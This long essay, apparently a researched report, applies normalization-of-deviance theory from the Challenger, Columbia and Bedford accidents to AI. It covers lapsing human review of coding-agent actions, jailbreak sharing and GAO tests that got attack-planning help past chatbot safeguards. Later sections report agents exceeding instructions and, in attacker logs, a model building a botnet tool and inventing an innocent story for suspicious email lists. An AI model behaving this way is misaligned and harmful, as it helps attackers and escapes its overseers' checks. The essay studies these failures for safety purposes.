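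Vaughan explains in an earlier chapter, *System Effects*, why none of this alarmed the engineers. When a clean flight followed a damaged one, they concluded that a fix had worked. When something happened under very unusual conditions, they thought it unlikely to happen again. When damage became routine, they took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. They could probably have found almost any pattern of damage reassuring, short of an accident.

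On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, which had the most ring damage. The forecast was colder. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed the advice by telephone. NASA managers attacked the engineers' charts, some of which contradicted the proposed limit. During a private break, four Thiokol managers overruled their engineers. When NASA's managers asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. The engineers did not know that many people at the other sites agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch.

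### Following the rules while the standard moved

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she said the official report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers", but in the archives she "found something completely different". Engineers tested the seals, argued over the numbers and sent their assessments through four levels of review. Because they had followed the rules, they believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. The "deviance" in her theory was originally the damage to the rings, which deviated from the design, and the engineers normalized it by reclassifying it as acceptable.

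Psych Safety is a little too generous to NASA when it summarizes her 1996 book as finding that "no rules were broken". The Commission found that nobody reported the 1981 damage at the top-level review before the next flight or entered it in the tracking system for such problems. It also found that NASA had minimized the problem in briefings, although some of its engineers had called the joint design "completely unacceptable" in 1979. But NASA usually relaxed its requirements on paper instead of ignoring them. By the end of 1982, it had accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure. The shuttle's requirements called for a working backup, so senior officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. They handled it outside the formal board that controlled the programme's requirements, although representatives of that board also signed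 it.

At NASA, stricter enforcement might have changed little, because the rules as amended permitted the launch. Popular retellings tend to leave this out. The programmer Simon Willison, for instance, introduces the theory in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) as being about organizations that get away with "ignoring safety protocols". If that were the whole problem, stricter enforcement would solve it.

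### Foam strikes before the loss of Columbia

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. The original specifications did not allow it to shed debris, because a light press of a thumbnail could mark parts of the shuttle's heat shield. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the shield so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle for flight if they had known this would happen.

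Under NASA's procedure, staff logged a serious foam loss as an "in-flight anomaly", and someone had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. In 1983 a large piece came off near the struts joining the shuttle to the tank. NASA repaired the tiles and closed the case without recording any correction to the foam. When foam came off the same place in 1992, one office closed its case by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another did not consider the loss "a flight or safety issue".

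In October 2002 foam broke off from the same spot again. This time managers declined to log it as an anomaly, asked for an explanation instead, and let the deadline slip until after the next two flights. The review for the first of those flights included a slide with the argument that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses from that spot. Those three flights were the relevant evidence on the danger of such losses, and three is too few to show that the danger was small. If each loss had, hypothetically, a one-in-four chance of destroying the shuttle, the shuttle would still have survived all three 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

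On January 16, 2003, foam from the same spot struck Columbia's wing during launch. The mission manager turned down engineers' requests for satellite photographs of the damage, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The Board later estimated that foam had come off that spot on about one flight in ten.

### Skipped checks at Bedford

In the 2014 crash at Bedford, Massachusetts, by contrast, the rule stayed the same and the pilots stopped following it. A Gulfstream G-IV business jet has a gust lock that holds its control surfaces still while it is parked. Pilots are supposed to release the lock when they start the engines, then move the controls through their full range to confirm they are free. On May 31 the crew did neither. According to AOPA's *Gulfstream crew attempted fatal takeoff with controls locked* (2015), they also delayed abandoning the takeoff after they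 noticed the problem. The jet ran off the runway into a ravine, and all seven people aboard died.

The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the jet's recorder data that the pilots had skipped a complete control check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. The agency called this "intentional, habitual noncompliance", according to Plane & Pilot's *The Gulfstream Gust Lock Crash*.

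The recorder data are unusually good evidence because they measure the habit directly over many flights instead of relying on anyone's memory. The pilots would have learned from each of those takeoffs that they could skip the check without consequence. Unlike NASA, they had no analysis to support that belief and no permission to act on it.

### Three other accounts of drift

Vaughan's theory explains how experts can reason their way into accepting a danger, but it fits Bedford less well, and other researchers have explained drift without such reasoning. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as having three boundaries, beyond which the organization runs out of money, the staff have too much work, or accidents happen. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff save effort to stay away from the second.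 Both pressures move work toward the third, which is harder to see because people notice costs and tiredness every day but may notice danger only after an accident. The Dutch hospital data fit this explanation, since nurses with more patients used more workarounds.

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, studied how two American fighter jets came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. In *Friendly Fire* (2000) he describes "practical drift", in which local practice slowly departs from written procedure. Each unit had adapted the rules to suit its own work, which did little harm while the units worked mostly apart. When their work overlapped, each expected the others to be following the written rules. The helicopters, for example, were transmitting an identification code that the fighter pilots did not expect in that area.

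René Amalberti and colleagues treat some rule-breaking as a normal part of work. In *Violations and Migrations in Health Care* (2006), they describe how staff move from what the rules allow into practices that the rules forbid but managers tolerate, because everyone saves time. A few people then go further than their colleagues would accept. Since an organization is unlikely to eliminate violations, the paper recommends monitoring them and limiting how far they go.

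These accounts may each fit different cases, but they suggest different remedies. Where Rasmussen's account fits, reducing the workload should help. A lighter workload would have done little for a NASA engineer who had sincerely concluded that the seals were safe. He needed someone with independent data to challenge him.

### Are these accounts built backwards from disasters?

Every case so far was studied because people died. Investigators who know the outcome can search years of records for the decisions that led to it and describe them as a gradual decline. Nobody holds an inquiry when an organization rightly relaxes a limit and never has an accident. Vaughan herself cautions that hindsight draws attention to failures and away from the mistakes that earlier reforms prevented.

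Investigators did not invent these patterns after the accidents, because much of the evidence already existed. NASA's staff wrote down the 0.090-inch figure in 1984, and the Gulfstream's recorder stored the data from each takeoff as it happened. Investigators could still be wrong about how often such patterns lead to disaster.

*Business Aviation Compliance with Manufacturer Required Flight Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), a study by the trade association NBAA, looked at how common skipped checks were after Bedford. Of 144,000 business flights, nearly 18%, or about 25,000, had an incomplete check or none, according to Flying's *NBAA Reports on Bizav Flight Crew Non Compliance*. Crashes like Bedford are rare, so almost all of those flights must have ended safely. The Bedford crew skipped the check far more often than most, but even a habit of skipping it usually has no consequences.

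The Board found the same pattern in the Columbia accident that Vaughan had described in her theory seven years earlier, but she worked on its staff as a researcher and writer, so its conclusions were not an independent test of her theory.

Vaughan's better answer to the objection is in her 2024 paper, which compares NASA with American air traffic control. Air traffic control was also short of money and under constant time pressure, but it did not fail. In 2004 controllers in the Boston region moved into a new radar centre with unfamiliar automated equipment, too few staff and a room so large that they could not hear one another. Since the 1990s they had had a legal right to help design new technology and working arrangements. They used it to redesign the room and reorganize the airspace, and they kept the system safe. Vaughan knew both outcomes when she compared the cases, and two cases cannot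 isolate a cause. But the comparison shows that departing from a standard is not always a sign of decline. Controllers had long adapted national procedures that did not suit their local airspace, and this helped them keep planes apart.

People inside an organization therefore need a way to tell a bad departure from a safety rule from a good one. One test is whether anyone has checked the reason for the limit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized NASA's managers for using past success to justify the next flight without any engineering analysis. The test can fail, though. NASA's engineers analysed Challenger's O-rings repeatedly and still misjudged the risk.

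### Approving what an AI agent does

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that Willison quotes at length. He criticized vendors and companies that let AI agents take consequential actions even though the underlying models are unreliable and an attacker can hide instructions in what they read. Usually nothing goes wrong, so vendors and their customers relax or drop human review "because 'it worked last time.'" They mistake the absence of a successful attack for security, much as NASA's managers treated past safe flights as evidence of safety. His argument does not concern users who get a chatbot to answer a question it has refused.

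Anthropic has since published figures on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of them. The 39% rejection rate for plans the agent submits is more revealing. Users evidently read some of what the agent asks them to approve, and probably pay much less attention to individual commands.

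An experiment supports this. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the results in support of a change to its product. But even if real users rejected dangerous commands twice as often, they would still approve nearly three quarters of them.

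This kind of inattention is closer to alarm fatigue than to Vaughan's theory, because a user can stop reading prompts without deciding that they are unnecessary. Changing the settings is more deliberate. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, although one option for doing this has "dangerously" in its name. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that allowed some commands without a prompt. Most of those rules were so broad that the agent could run nearly anything, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

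In August 2026 Anthropic stopped relying on these prompts by default for many of its customers. In "auto mode", a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands used in the experiment. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the system with synthetic examples, and the classifier missed 7% of them after Anthropic improved it. NASA's managers did no comparable testing before they accepted the foam losses of 2002.

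The case for the new default still depends on comparing it with users who had largely stopped reading. That comparison is sensible because it reflects what people do, but it also means that their inattention helped set the standard for the safeguard that replaced their review. Anthropic acknowledged in the earlier post that the classifier had missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. It wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviewed every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

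### Whose norms could shift?

Vaughan's theory describes a group whose members share a standard, make the same kind of decision repeatedly and build on earlier decisions. An AI developer's staff fit it best. They set the limits, have the authority to relax them, see what happens afterwards and work under pressure to release products. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents went too far, such as deleting shared copies of code after misreading an instruction or trying to alter a live database. A log like this can give early warning, but only if people act on it. NASA logged foam losses for years but closed the cases one at a time.

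The theory also applies to a company that uses AI, if the company has a rule to depart from. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers toward switching off the checks altogether. This resembles Rasmussen's model more than Vaughan's, since the engineers wanted to save effort. Snook's model suggests another danger. A company's security team could write a policy that assumes a person reads every prompt, while the programmers have set the agent to run most commands without asking. Each group may think the other is providing the protection, and neither will find out until something goes wrong.

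The theory fits the general public least well. The novelist, the biologist and the hobbyist do not belong to one group, and many people who get round a refusal never accepted the developer's rule. They also get no useful feedback. NASA's engineers could at least examine the burned O-rings, but a novelist who gets his poisoning scene does not learn whether the filter would still stop a poisoner.

Online communities are a partial exception, because role players who teach one another to get past filters do share a practice. But evasion may already be ordinary when a newcomer arrives, in which case the group has not drifted from any standard of its own. There is also no good evidence of a drift among users in general. People in the British survey were asked only once whether they had tried to get a refused output, so their answers cannot show whether people had become more willing to try.

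## Does working around small restrictions lead people on to harmful acts?

People who belong to no group with a shared safety standard could still change as individuals. Someone who gets used to evading small restrictions might one day evade one that matters. This worry combines three claims: practice may make people better at evasion, it may make them less uneasy about it, and while looking for a method they may meet people who do harm and can teach them to do it too.

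Each of these claims can be true without the others. A novelist may become expert at disguising requests and never want anything worse than a poisoning scene, and a teenager may fall in with criminals before he has any such skill. All three concern what the same person does later, not whether a poisoner learns the novelist's trick.

### Selection or causation?

Suppose a survey found that people who get around AI safeguards for harmless reasons are far more likely than other users to misuse AI later. Getting around the safeguards might still not have made any of them more likely to do so. People who are willing to do harm are probably also more willing to break small rules, so this group would include more of them from the start, which researchers call selection.

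Selection alone can create a large difference between users who evade restrictions and users who don't. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, 1,000 are willing to do harm. Of these, 80% evade small restrictions, as do 20% of the other 99,000. That makes 20,600 evaders, of whom 800, or 3.9%, are willing to do harm. Among the 79,400 users who evade nothing, the share is 0.25%. Evaders are about 15 times as likely to be willing to do harm, even though evading a restriction never made anyone worse in this example.

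To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases where evasion depends on something other than a person's own character. They can randomly give some people the means or a reason to evade, then compare everyone in that group with everyone in a control group. Sometimes an outside event that pushes many ordinary people into evasion at once allows a nearly equivalent comparison. Following the same people for years provides weaker evidence, because unrecorded differences may explain the result, as with the Dutch nurses.

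### China's block on Instagram

On September 29, 2014, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. To keep using it, people in mainland China needed a virtual private network, or VPN, which routes traffic through a computer abroad. A VPN also gave them access to every other site the government blocked. Two political scientists used the sudden block to study what people did with that access.

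In a sample of Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the researchers found that the number of daily users fell from 6,368 to 3,376 after the block, so about 53% kept using Instagram, presumably through a VPN. One VPN app rose in a day from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. The researchers roughly estimated that 8 to 16 million people evaded the block.

Many of them then went to other blocked sites. The government had blocked Twitter in mainland China since 2009, but the rate at which people there opened accounts jumped by more than 600% that day. Sign-ups did not jump in Hong Kong, where Twitter was available and the protests were taking place, so the protests are unlikely to explain the increase. The new users did not look like dissidents. Almost 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, and only 1% of their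 first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3% for established users. By their second day, they mentioned it about as often as established users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, also rose by around 160,000, although those counts cover readers worldwide.

The researchers call this a gateway effect. People wanted their photographs back, and the tool they used to get them also unblocked everything else. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, the Twitter users who had joined in the week of the block included about three times as many people who discussed his death as a normal week's sign-ups would have. But about six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so each was only about half as likely as an ordinary new user to discuss it.

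The Instagram block is good evidence that a harmless evasion can lead to wider exposure, because the government, not the users, chose when it began. It isn't evidence that evasion weakens people's scruples, since the newcomers needed only a new tool and some curiosity. It also isn't evidence about harmful acts, since reading about Tiananmen hurts nobody, even though the government objects to it. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found a similar pattern during the pandemic, though two of them had also studied the Instagram block.

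How well the comparison fits AI depends on what the user learns. A novelist who disguises one scene learns a trick that works for one kind of request. If he switches to a model with no safeguards, he has something much more like a VPN, because it will also answer questions he has not thought of yet.

The political scientists expected gateway effects mainly where a restriction is sudden, the blocked thing is hard to replace, and punishment for evasion is unlikely. A new AI filter can be sudden, and few users expect punishment. But a biologist whose question is blocked can often take it to another provider without learning anything about evasion, because most of the models that Weidener and colleagues tested rarely refused harmless protein-design tasks.

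### Free access for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, randomly gave some university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, while a control group's access remained censored. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 and involved 1,400 students, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre. Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* gives the number as 1,800.

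Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to read it, and those students kept reading after the encouragement stopped. Their knowledge, beliefs and plans also changed. According to the American Economic Association, they became more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of its government and more likely to plan on leaving the country. Students passed some of what they learned to others, but the effect was small.

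The two results seem to conflict because the people in them had different reasons to act. Instagram users wanted to keep an existing habit, and once they had gone to the trouble of getting a VPN, they explored. The students received a tool they had not asked for, and most had little interest in what it opened; Yang said that people need to be told where to look.

Because the Beijing experiment used random assignment, it is the better test of whether the ability to evade restrictions changes people by itself, and it suggests that the ability changes little. If AI users are similar, a hobbyist who learns to get past a filter will not start wanting instructions for a weapon just because he could now get them. But encouragement had a lasting effect, which suggests that someone able to evade restrictions may need only brief encouragement from another person to change, and that the people around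 him therefore matter more than his skill.

### Does cheating become easier with practice?

The best-known evidence for the claim about scruples comes from *The slippery slope* (2015), by Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, which reports four experiments on whether people cheat more when the temptation grows gradually. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of them. In three rounds, 73 students solved maths problems, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope, unaware that hidden codes let the researchers check their claims. One group earned $2.50 for each correct answer throughout, a second earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and a third earned $0.25, then $1.00, then $2.50. Students in the third group cheated at twice the rate of the others.

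In another of these experiments, 92 people looked at a screen of dots 50 times and reported which side had more. They earned more for naming one particular side, right or wrong. Some participants got more and more chances to cheat as the task went on, while others got their chances only in the last five rounds. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalysed the data and counted the people who ended up cheating at every opportunity. Among those whose chances increased gradually, 26.1% did so, compared with 6.5% of the others. If the groups were equal in size, that is 12 people against 3.

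Weaker scruples are one explanation for the gradual group's cheating. Another is that this group had longer to notice that nobody corrected false answers, so they learned more about the task without their scruples changing. Reeck and Ariely asked participants how far they excused such cheating, and those who excused it more were also more likely to cheat continuously. But by their count, all the continuous cheaters had begun cheating that way before they answered those questions, so the cheaters may have come up with their excuses afterwards.

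Reeck and Ariely also reanalysed a 2016 brain-imaging study that Ariely had co-written. In it, 55 people looked at pictures of jars of pennies and advised a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money each jar held. When exaggeration paid the adviser at the partner's expense, the average exaggeration grew over 60 rounds, with a correlation of 0.66 between the round number and the size of the lie. This correlation is based on group averages, so any one person's lies probably grew much less steadily. Brain scans of 25 participants showed a declining response to dishonesty in a region that other studies have linked with emotion. The researchers inferred that the discomfort that normally limits lying wears off.

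Lies in the pennies experiment also grew when both the adviser and the partner gained from them. They did not grow when the adviser lost money by lying or, in a follow-up with 25 people, when only the partner benefited. Escalation thus seemed to require a gain for the liar, but it did not require a victim. Circumvention might therefore change a person even when nobody gets hurt.

Resentment may speed up the process. Reeck and Ariely also reanalysed data from 89 people who did the dots task four times. Before each round, they played a rigged slot machine that always won $2.50 for some people and always lost $2.50 for the others. Among the losers, 38.3% ended up cheating continuously in the first round and 66.0% in the fourth. Among the winners, the share rose from 19.0% to 26.2%. The losers may have felt cheated, or they may just have wanted their money back. A user also has a grievance when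 a filter keeps blocking their harmless question, though usually not a financial one.

All these experiments measured whether people repeated or enlarged the same kind of lie within a session, for small sums. The fear is that AI users will move from a harmless evasion to a different and much worse act. Reeck and Ariely have a little evidence on this. After another dots experiment, with 79 people, they asked participants about stealing paper from work. Continuous cheaters judged the theft about as harshly as everyone else did, but expected to feel less ashamed if they did it. That was one difference among several questions, and people who feel little shame may have been more willing to cheat in the first place.

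In that experiment, 45.0% of the people who saw a running total of their earnings became continuous cheaters, compared with only 10.3% of those who saw a running count of their own answers. If a reminder of what they are doing can stop so many people, they probably still have scruples about cheating.

### How well the experiments have held up

Other experiments have produced the opposite result. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reports four experiments on whether people reach serious bribery by small steps. Participants were more likely to commit it when the opportunity came abruptly than after they had engaged in minor corruption. Perhaps the results differ because a single large bribe requires a person to overcome their conscience only once, while each lie about dots is almost too small to notice. If so, people may escalate gradually only when the steps don't feel like decisions.

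The evidence that lies grow with repetition is also mixed. In the first experiment of the 2022 paper *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, dishonesty tended to decline over time. The researchers suggested that the payment method might explain the difference. They had paid participants for every successful trial, so the participants may have grown used to the rewards and lost interest in them. The pennies experiment paid for only one trial, drawn at random.

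Ariely's involvement is another reason for caution. In 2012 he and four co-authors published a paper reporting that people are more honest when they sign a form at the beginning instead of the end. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), which all five co-wrote, reported that the effect could not be reproduced. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 because of evidence that someone had fabricated data in one of its experiments. Ariely has denied fabricating the data. The pennies experiment is a different study with different co-authors, and the retraction does not show that anything is wrong with it. But his reanalysis of its data is not independent confirmation.

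Neither the 2015 and 2016 escalation papers nor the two studies of Chinese censorship appear to have been retracted. But there appears to be no large independent replication of the escalation experiments, and their groups were so small that the effects could easily be much weaker than the published figures.

### Making up for a lapse

People sometimes react to their own misbehaviour by behaving better. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combines 132 experimental results from 14,443 people. In the experiments, people did, remembered or imagined something bad and then had a chance to do something good or bad. In studies that measured good behaviour, such as volunteering, people did somewhat more of it after a lapse, by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.37), which psychologists usually call a small difference.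 Ferguson and colleagues found no condition in which a bad act reliably led to more bad acts.

This is a far larger body of evidence than the escalation experiments, and it counts against any general rule that small wrongs lead to bigger ones. It doesn't refute Welsh and colleagues, because most of these studies looked at one act followed by another and might miss a slide over dozens of small steps. An average can also hide people who move in opposite directions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* describes psychologist Shu Zhang's hypothesis that cautious people are more likely to repeat a lapse because it has become their status quo, while others try to make amends.

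People compensate for a lapse only if they feel some guilt, and many benign circumventers feel none. One respondent to the British chatbot survey insisted they had done "nothing wrong". Such a person has nothing to make up for, but has not practised overcoming scruples either. The laboratory evidence on cheating, whether it points to escalation or compensation, therefore applies best to users who know they are deceiving someone, such as a security tester who falsely claims to have permission.

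Some enthusiasts think of jailbreaking as a public service, and the psychological theory of moral licensing holds that a good deed makes people feel entitled to a bad one. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) combines 115 experiments involving 21,770 participants. After correction for journals' preference for positive results, the effect was 0.51 standard deviations when other people were watching and −0.01 when nobody was. Most people talk to chatbots alone, so licensing is a poor explanation for what they do with them, though it might apply to those who show off their results online.

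### From game cheats to cybercrime

Evidence on the influence of peers comes mostly from the police. Britain's National Crime Agency, which fights serious and organised crime, based *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) on interviews with young offenders, its own intelligence and academic studies. According to the BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*, many of the offenders had started on websites about cheating at games or forums about modifying them, then moved to criminal hacking forums. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming Websites Influencing The Next Generation of Cybercriminals* lists their main motives as the challenge, a sense of accomplishment and a reputation among their peers, with money often secondary.

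These motives resemble those of the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed, who talked about fun, curiosity and attention. But the agency interviewed only a few people, all of whom the police had arrested or cautioned, and it acknowledged the small sample as a limitation of its report.

Researchers cannot learn how risky game cheating is from offenders alone, however many they interview, because they also need to count the teenagers who cheated at games and did nothing worse. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 serious hackers began with game cheats. If only 1,000 teenagers used cheats, the risk of becoming a serious hacker was 80%, but if a million did, it was less than one in a thousand. The offenders would give the same answers in both cases. To find out whether cheating raises the risk, researchers also need to know what share of teenagers who didn't cheat became hackers.

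The National Crime Agency has since published some of the missing numbers. Its survey of children aged 10 to 16 found that 20% did things that violate the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against unauthorized access to computers. The figure was 25% among those who played games. If one child in five breaks this law, most of them must never become career criminals. The rate could be higher among gamers because gaming leads children to break the law, or because children who like computers are more likely to do both.

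The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) comes closest to giving a rate of progression. It looked at 67 young people involved in denial-of-service attacks, which overload a connection with traffic until it stops working. Young gamers can hire such attacks cheaply to knock an opponent offline. Eight of the 67, or 12%, went on to more serious computer crime. Because the sample is so small, the true rate among similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 22%. These 67 had already attacked someone and come to official attention, so the rate for children who only cheat at games is probably far lower. The agency stresses that the vast majority of online gamers never move into cybercrime.

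Some details in the 2022 report support the claim about the influence of company. Most low-level offenders stopped after contact with the police or after leaving the groups that had influenced them, and friends who shared an interest in computing encouraged one another to go further. Gaming and hacking forums are often on the same websites. But girls and women make up about 40% of British gamers and under 1% of the people referred to the agency's prevention scheme, so playing games can't be enough to draw people in. The agency suggests that hostile forums may keep women away from the conversations where others learn about the tools, but it says the reasons are unclear.

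The same report also contains evidence for the skill explanation. Many of the offenders who could break into networks had used that ability to get past school and parental controls, or had tried it out on their school. Getting past these small restrictions often involves no wish to hurt anyone, but it uses the techniques of serious intruders. Even so, the agency thinks an interest in technology is the main driver of progression. That would again point to selection, because a curious teenager would be likely both to defeat the school filter and to go on to harder targets.

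Studying everyone who joins a gaming forum is a better design than interviewing offenders, because forum data include the many members who never become key actors. *From Playing Games to Committing Crimes* (Hughes, Collier and Hutchings, 2019) moves in this direction by testing methods for predicting the key actors on such a forum. But these predictions could succeed even if the forum influenced no one, because a member's early posts may reveal an inclination they had before joining.

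The comparison with AI is closest where users learn their methods from other people. A user who rewords a refused question at home meets no one new by doing so, and role players who exchange advice on Reddit mostly meet other role players. A hobbyist who looks for the same advice on a forum where people also trade stolen passwords is closer to the young gamers' position.

### Following AI users over time

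No published study appears to have tracked whether AI users who get around a refusal of a harmless request later seek help with something harmful. Developers are best placed to do this research because they already keep account records and can see requests the same user made months apart.

A developer introducing a stricter filter could avoid the selection problem by giving the filter to a random half of its users for a few weeks, then returning everyone to the same settings and comparing the two halves a year later. The comparison would have to include all users in each half, not only those who evaded the filter, because evaders select themselves. Reviewers would have to judge later requests by the same standard, without knowing which users had been given the stricter filter. If the half with more wrongful blocks later made more harmful requests, the blocks would be a cause, most plausibly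 through the evasion they provoked, though anger at the developer could contribute.

Such a study would need to be very large. If one user in 10,000 seriously misuses the service, a group of 100,000 contains about ten such people, and chance could easily make it six or fourteen. Some users would also leave for other providers, and those who had come to want something dangerous might leave first. The developer could more easily measure an intermediate step, such as whether users who evade a filter on fiction later try to evade one on weapons.

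Users' later behaviour could also help to show whether they have only learned a trick or their scruples have weakened. A user who has only learned a trick should become more of a risk where the trick works, while one whose scruples have weakened should also become readier to do harmful things that no safeguard blocks, such as using an ordinary writing tool to draft a lie.

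## Do methods found by well-meaning users reach people who mean harm?

A novelist who learns to disguise a request for a poisoning scene so that an AI will answer it may never want anything more harmful, but if he posts the method online, a poisoner can read it. The post adds to the danger only if the poisoner finds it while it still works and had no other way to get the same answer. In the meantime, other users may improve the method, and the developer may notice it and repair the safeguard.

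### How jailbreaks spread

Harmless users share the methods they find. The jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed published theirs, partly for the attention, and role players on Reddit explain to newcomers how to get past filters.

Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 for *Do Anything Now* (2024), the best-known study of this sharing. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, cites their finding of 131 "jailbreak communities" on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. The term is a little misleading because these communities were clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups that people joined. But the clusters are good evidence that users copied and adapted one another's work, and 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days.

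Developers could be slow to respond. Shen and colleagues found five prompts that got forbidden answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 95% of the time, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. Those models are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a newer count on the same scale. The study also could not establish who read the prompts, so a post with 10,000 readers may have reached several people who meant harm or none.

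Developers can also read the forums where users post methods publicly, and can use the jailbreaks collected there to train defences. A method shared only among a few friends reaches fewer people who might misuse it, but it may work for longer.

### Published prompts and persistent users

By 2026 developers had become better at blocking well-known jailbreaks. Hussain tested ChatGPT between March and May of that year and found that it often refused requests containing commonly reported jailbreak phrases.

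The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had a similar experience when it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Its investigators asked two of the platforms about a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two about an attack on the electrical grid. According to Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), a commentator's account of the tests, the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started with prompts from published sources, including academic studies, and these failed on all four platforms.

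The investigators then improvised, basing each new prompt on the model's last answer. All four platforms gave them information that GAO judged usable for planning an attack. This took under 12 hours per platform, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The prompts triggered safeguards in every test, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got past them with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques".

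A developer can block a particular prompt once it is public, but blocking a general approach that people can adapt is much harder. If the GAO tests are typical, the jailbreak prompts that enthusiasts post may matter less than the techniques readers learn from them. The investigators may not have needed to learn from such posts, though, since many people who get an unhelpful answer will try asking another way.

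The tests were small because investigators tried each platform only once. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), all four companies said they had since improved their safeguards. The information was not new, although the models assembled it within hours, a task GAO thought would otherwise take weeks or months. Investigators checked the information with a bomb squad commander and visited suggested locations, but they built nothing, so they could not confirm that every step would work.

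GAO's investigators were also benign circumventers, but unlike enthusiasts who post screenshots to impress each other, they took care not to spread their methods. They left the techniques out of the public report and gave their findings to the companies on request.

### Prompts recovered from attackers

The most direct evidence of what attackers do comes from prompt logs that hackers left exposed on machines running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected the logs for *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026). Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that the hackers ranged from novices to experts and mostly used closed models, which run only on their developers' servers.

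In the logs, hackers used no sophisticated jailbreaks. They said that they owned the equipment or were taking part in an authorized security test, and they often didn't have to prove it. According to Talos, a simple "I'm allowed to do this" was enough "most of the time".

One user, who seemed to know little about programming, claimed to be testing a home network against denial-of-service attacks, the kind young gamers pay for to knock opponents offline. The model asked some questions and then wrote the software. It began to object when later messages made clear that the software was controlling other people's Android televisions, but by then the tool worked and the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them.

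In another set of logs, an operator wanted to email tens of millions of addresses to find out which ones still worked. The model objected that the recipients had not signed up for anything and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator replied that the addresses belonged to former members of his own website, the model withdrew its objection. It also made up an innocent explanation for the names of the address lists, several of which suggested that the addresses belonged to other companies' customers.

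Neither of these users needed a method from a forum. But Talos did not count how many attempts succeeded or find out where the hackers had learned what to say, so "most of the time" is its researchers' impression of the logs they found. Those logs came from people careless enough to leave them exposed. Hackers who study jailbreaks closely may be better at hiding their logs, so the ones Talos found may underrepresent them.

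Some attackers planned ahead. Talos describes Hephaestus, a toolkit whose operators designed it to avoid refusals and used it to break into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. The researchers found little or no sign that a model had resisted. They expect more private toolkits like this one, because attackers can now use AI to write and improve them. Attackers could share these toolkits with one another without involving any well-meaning user.

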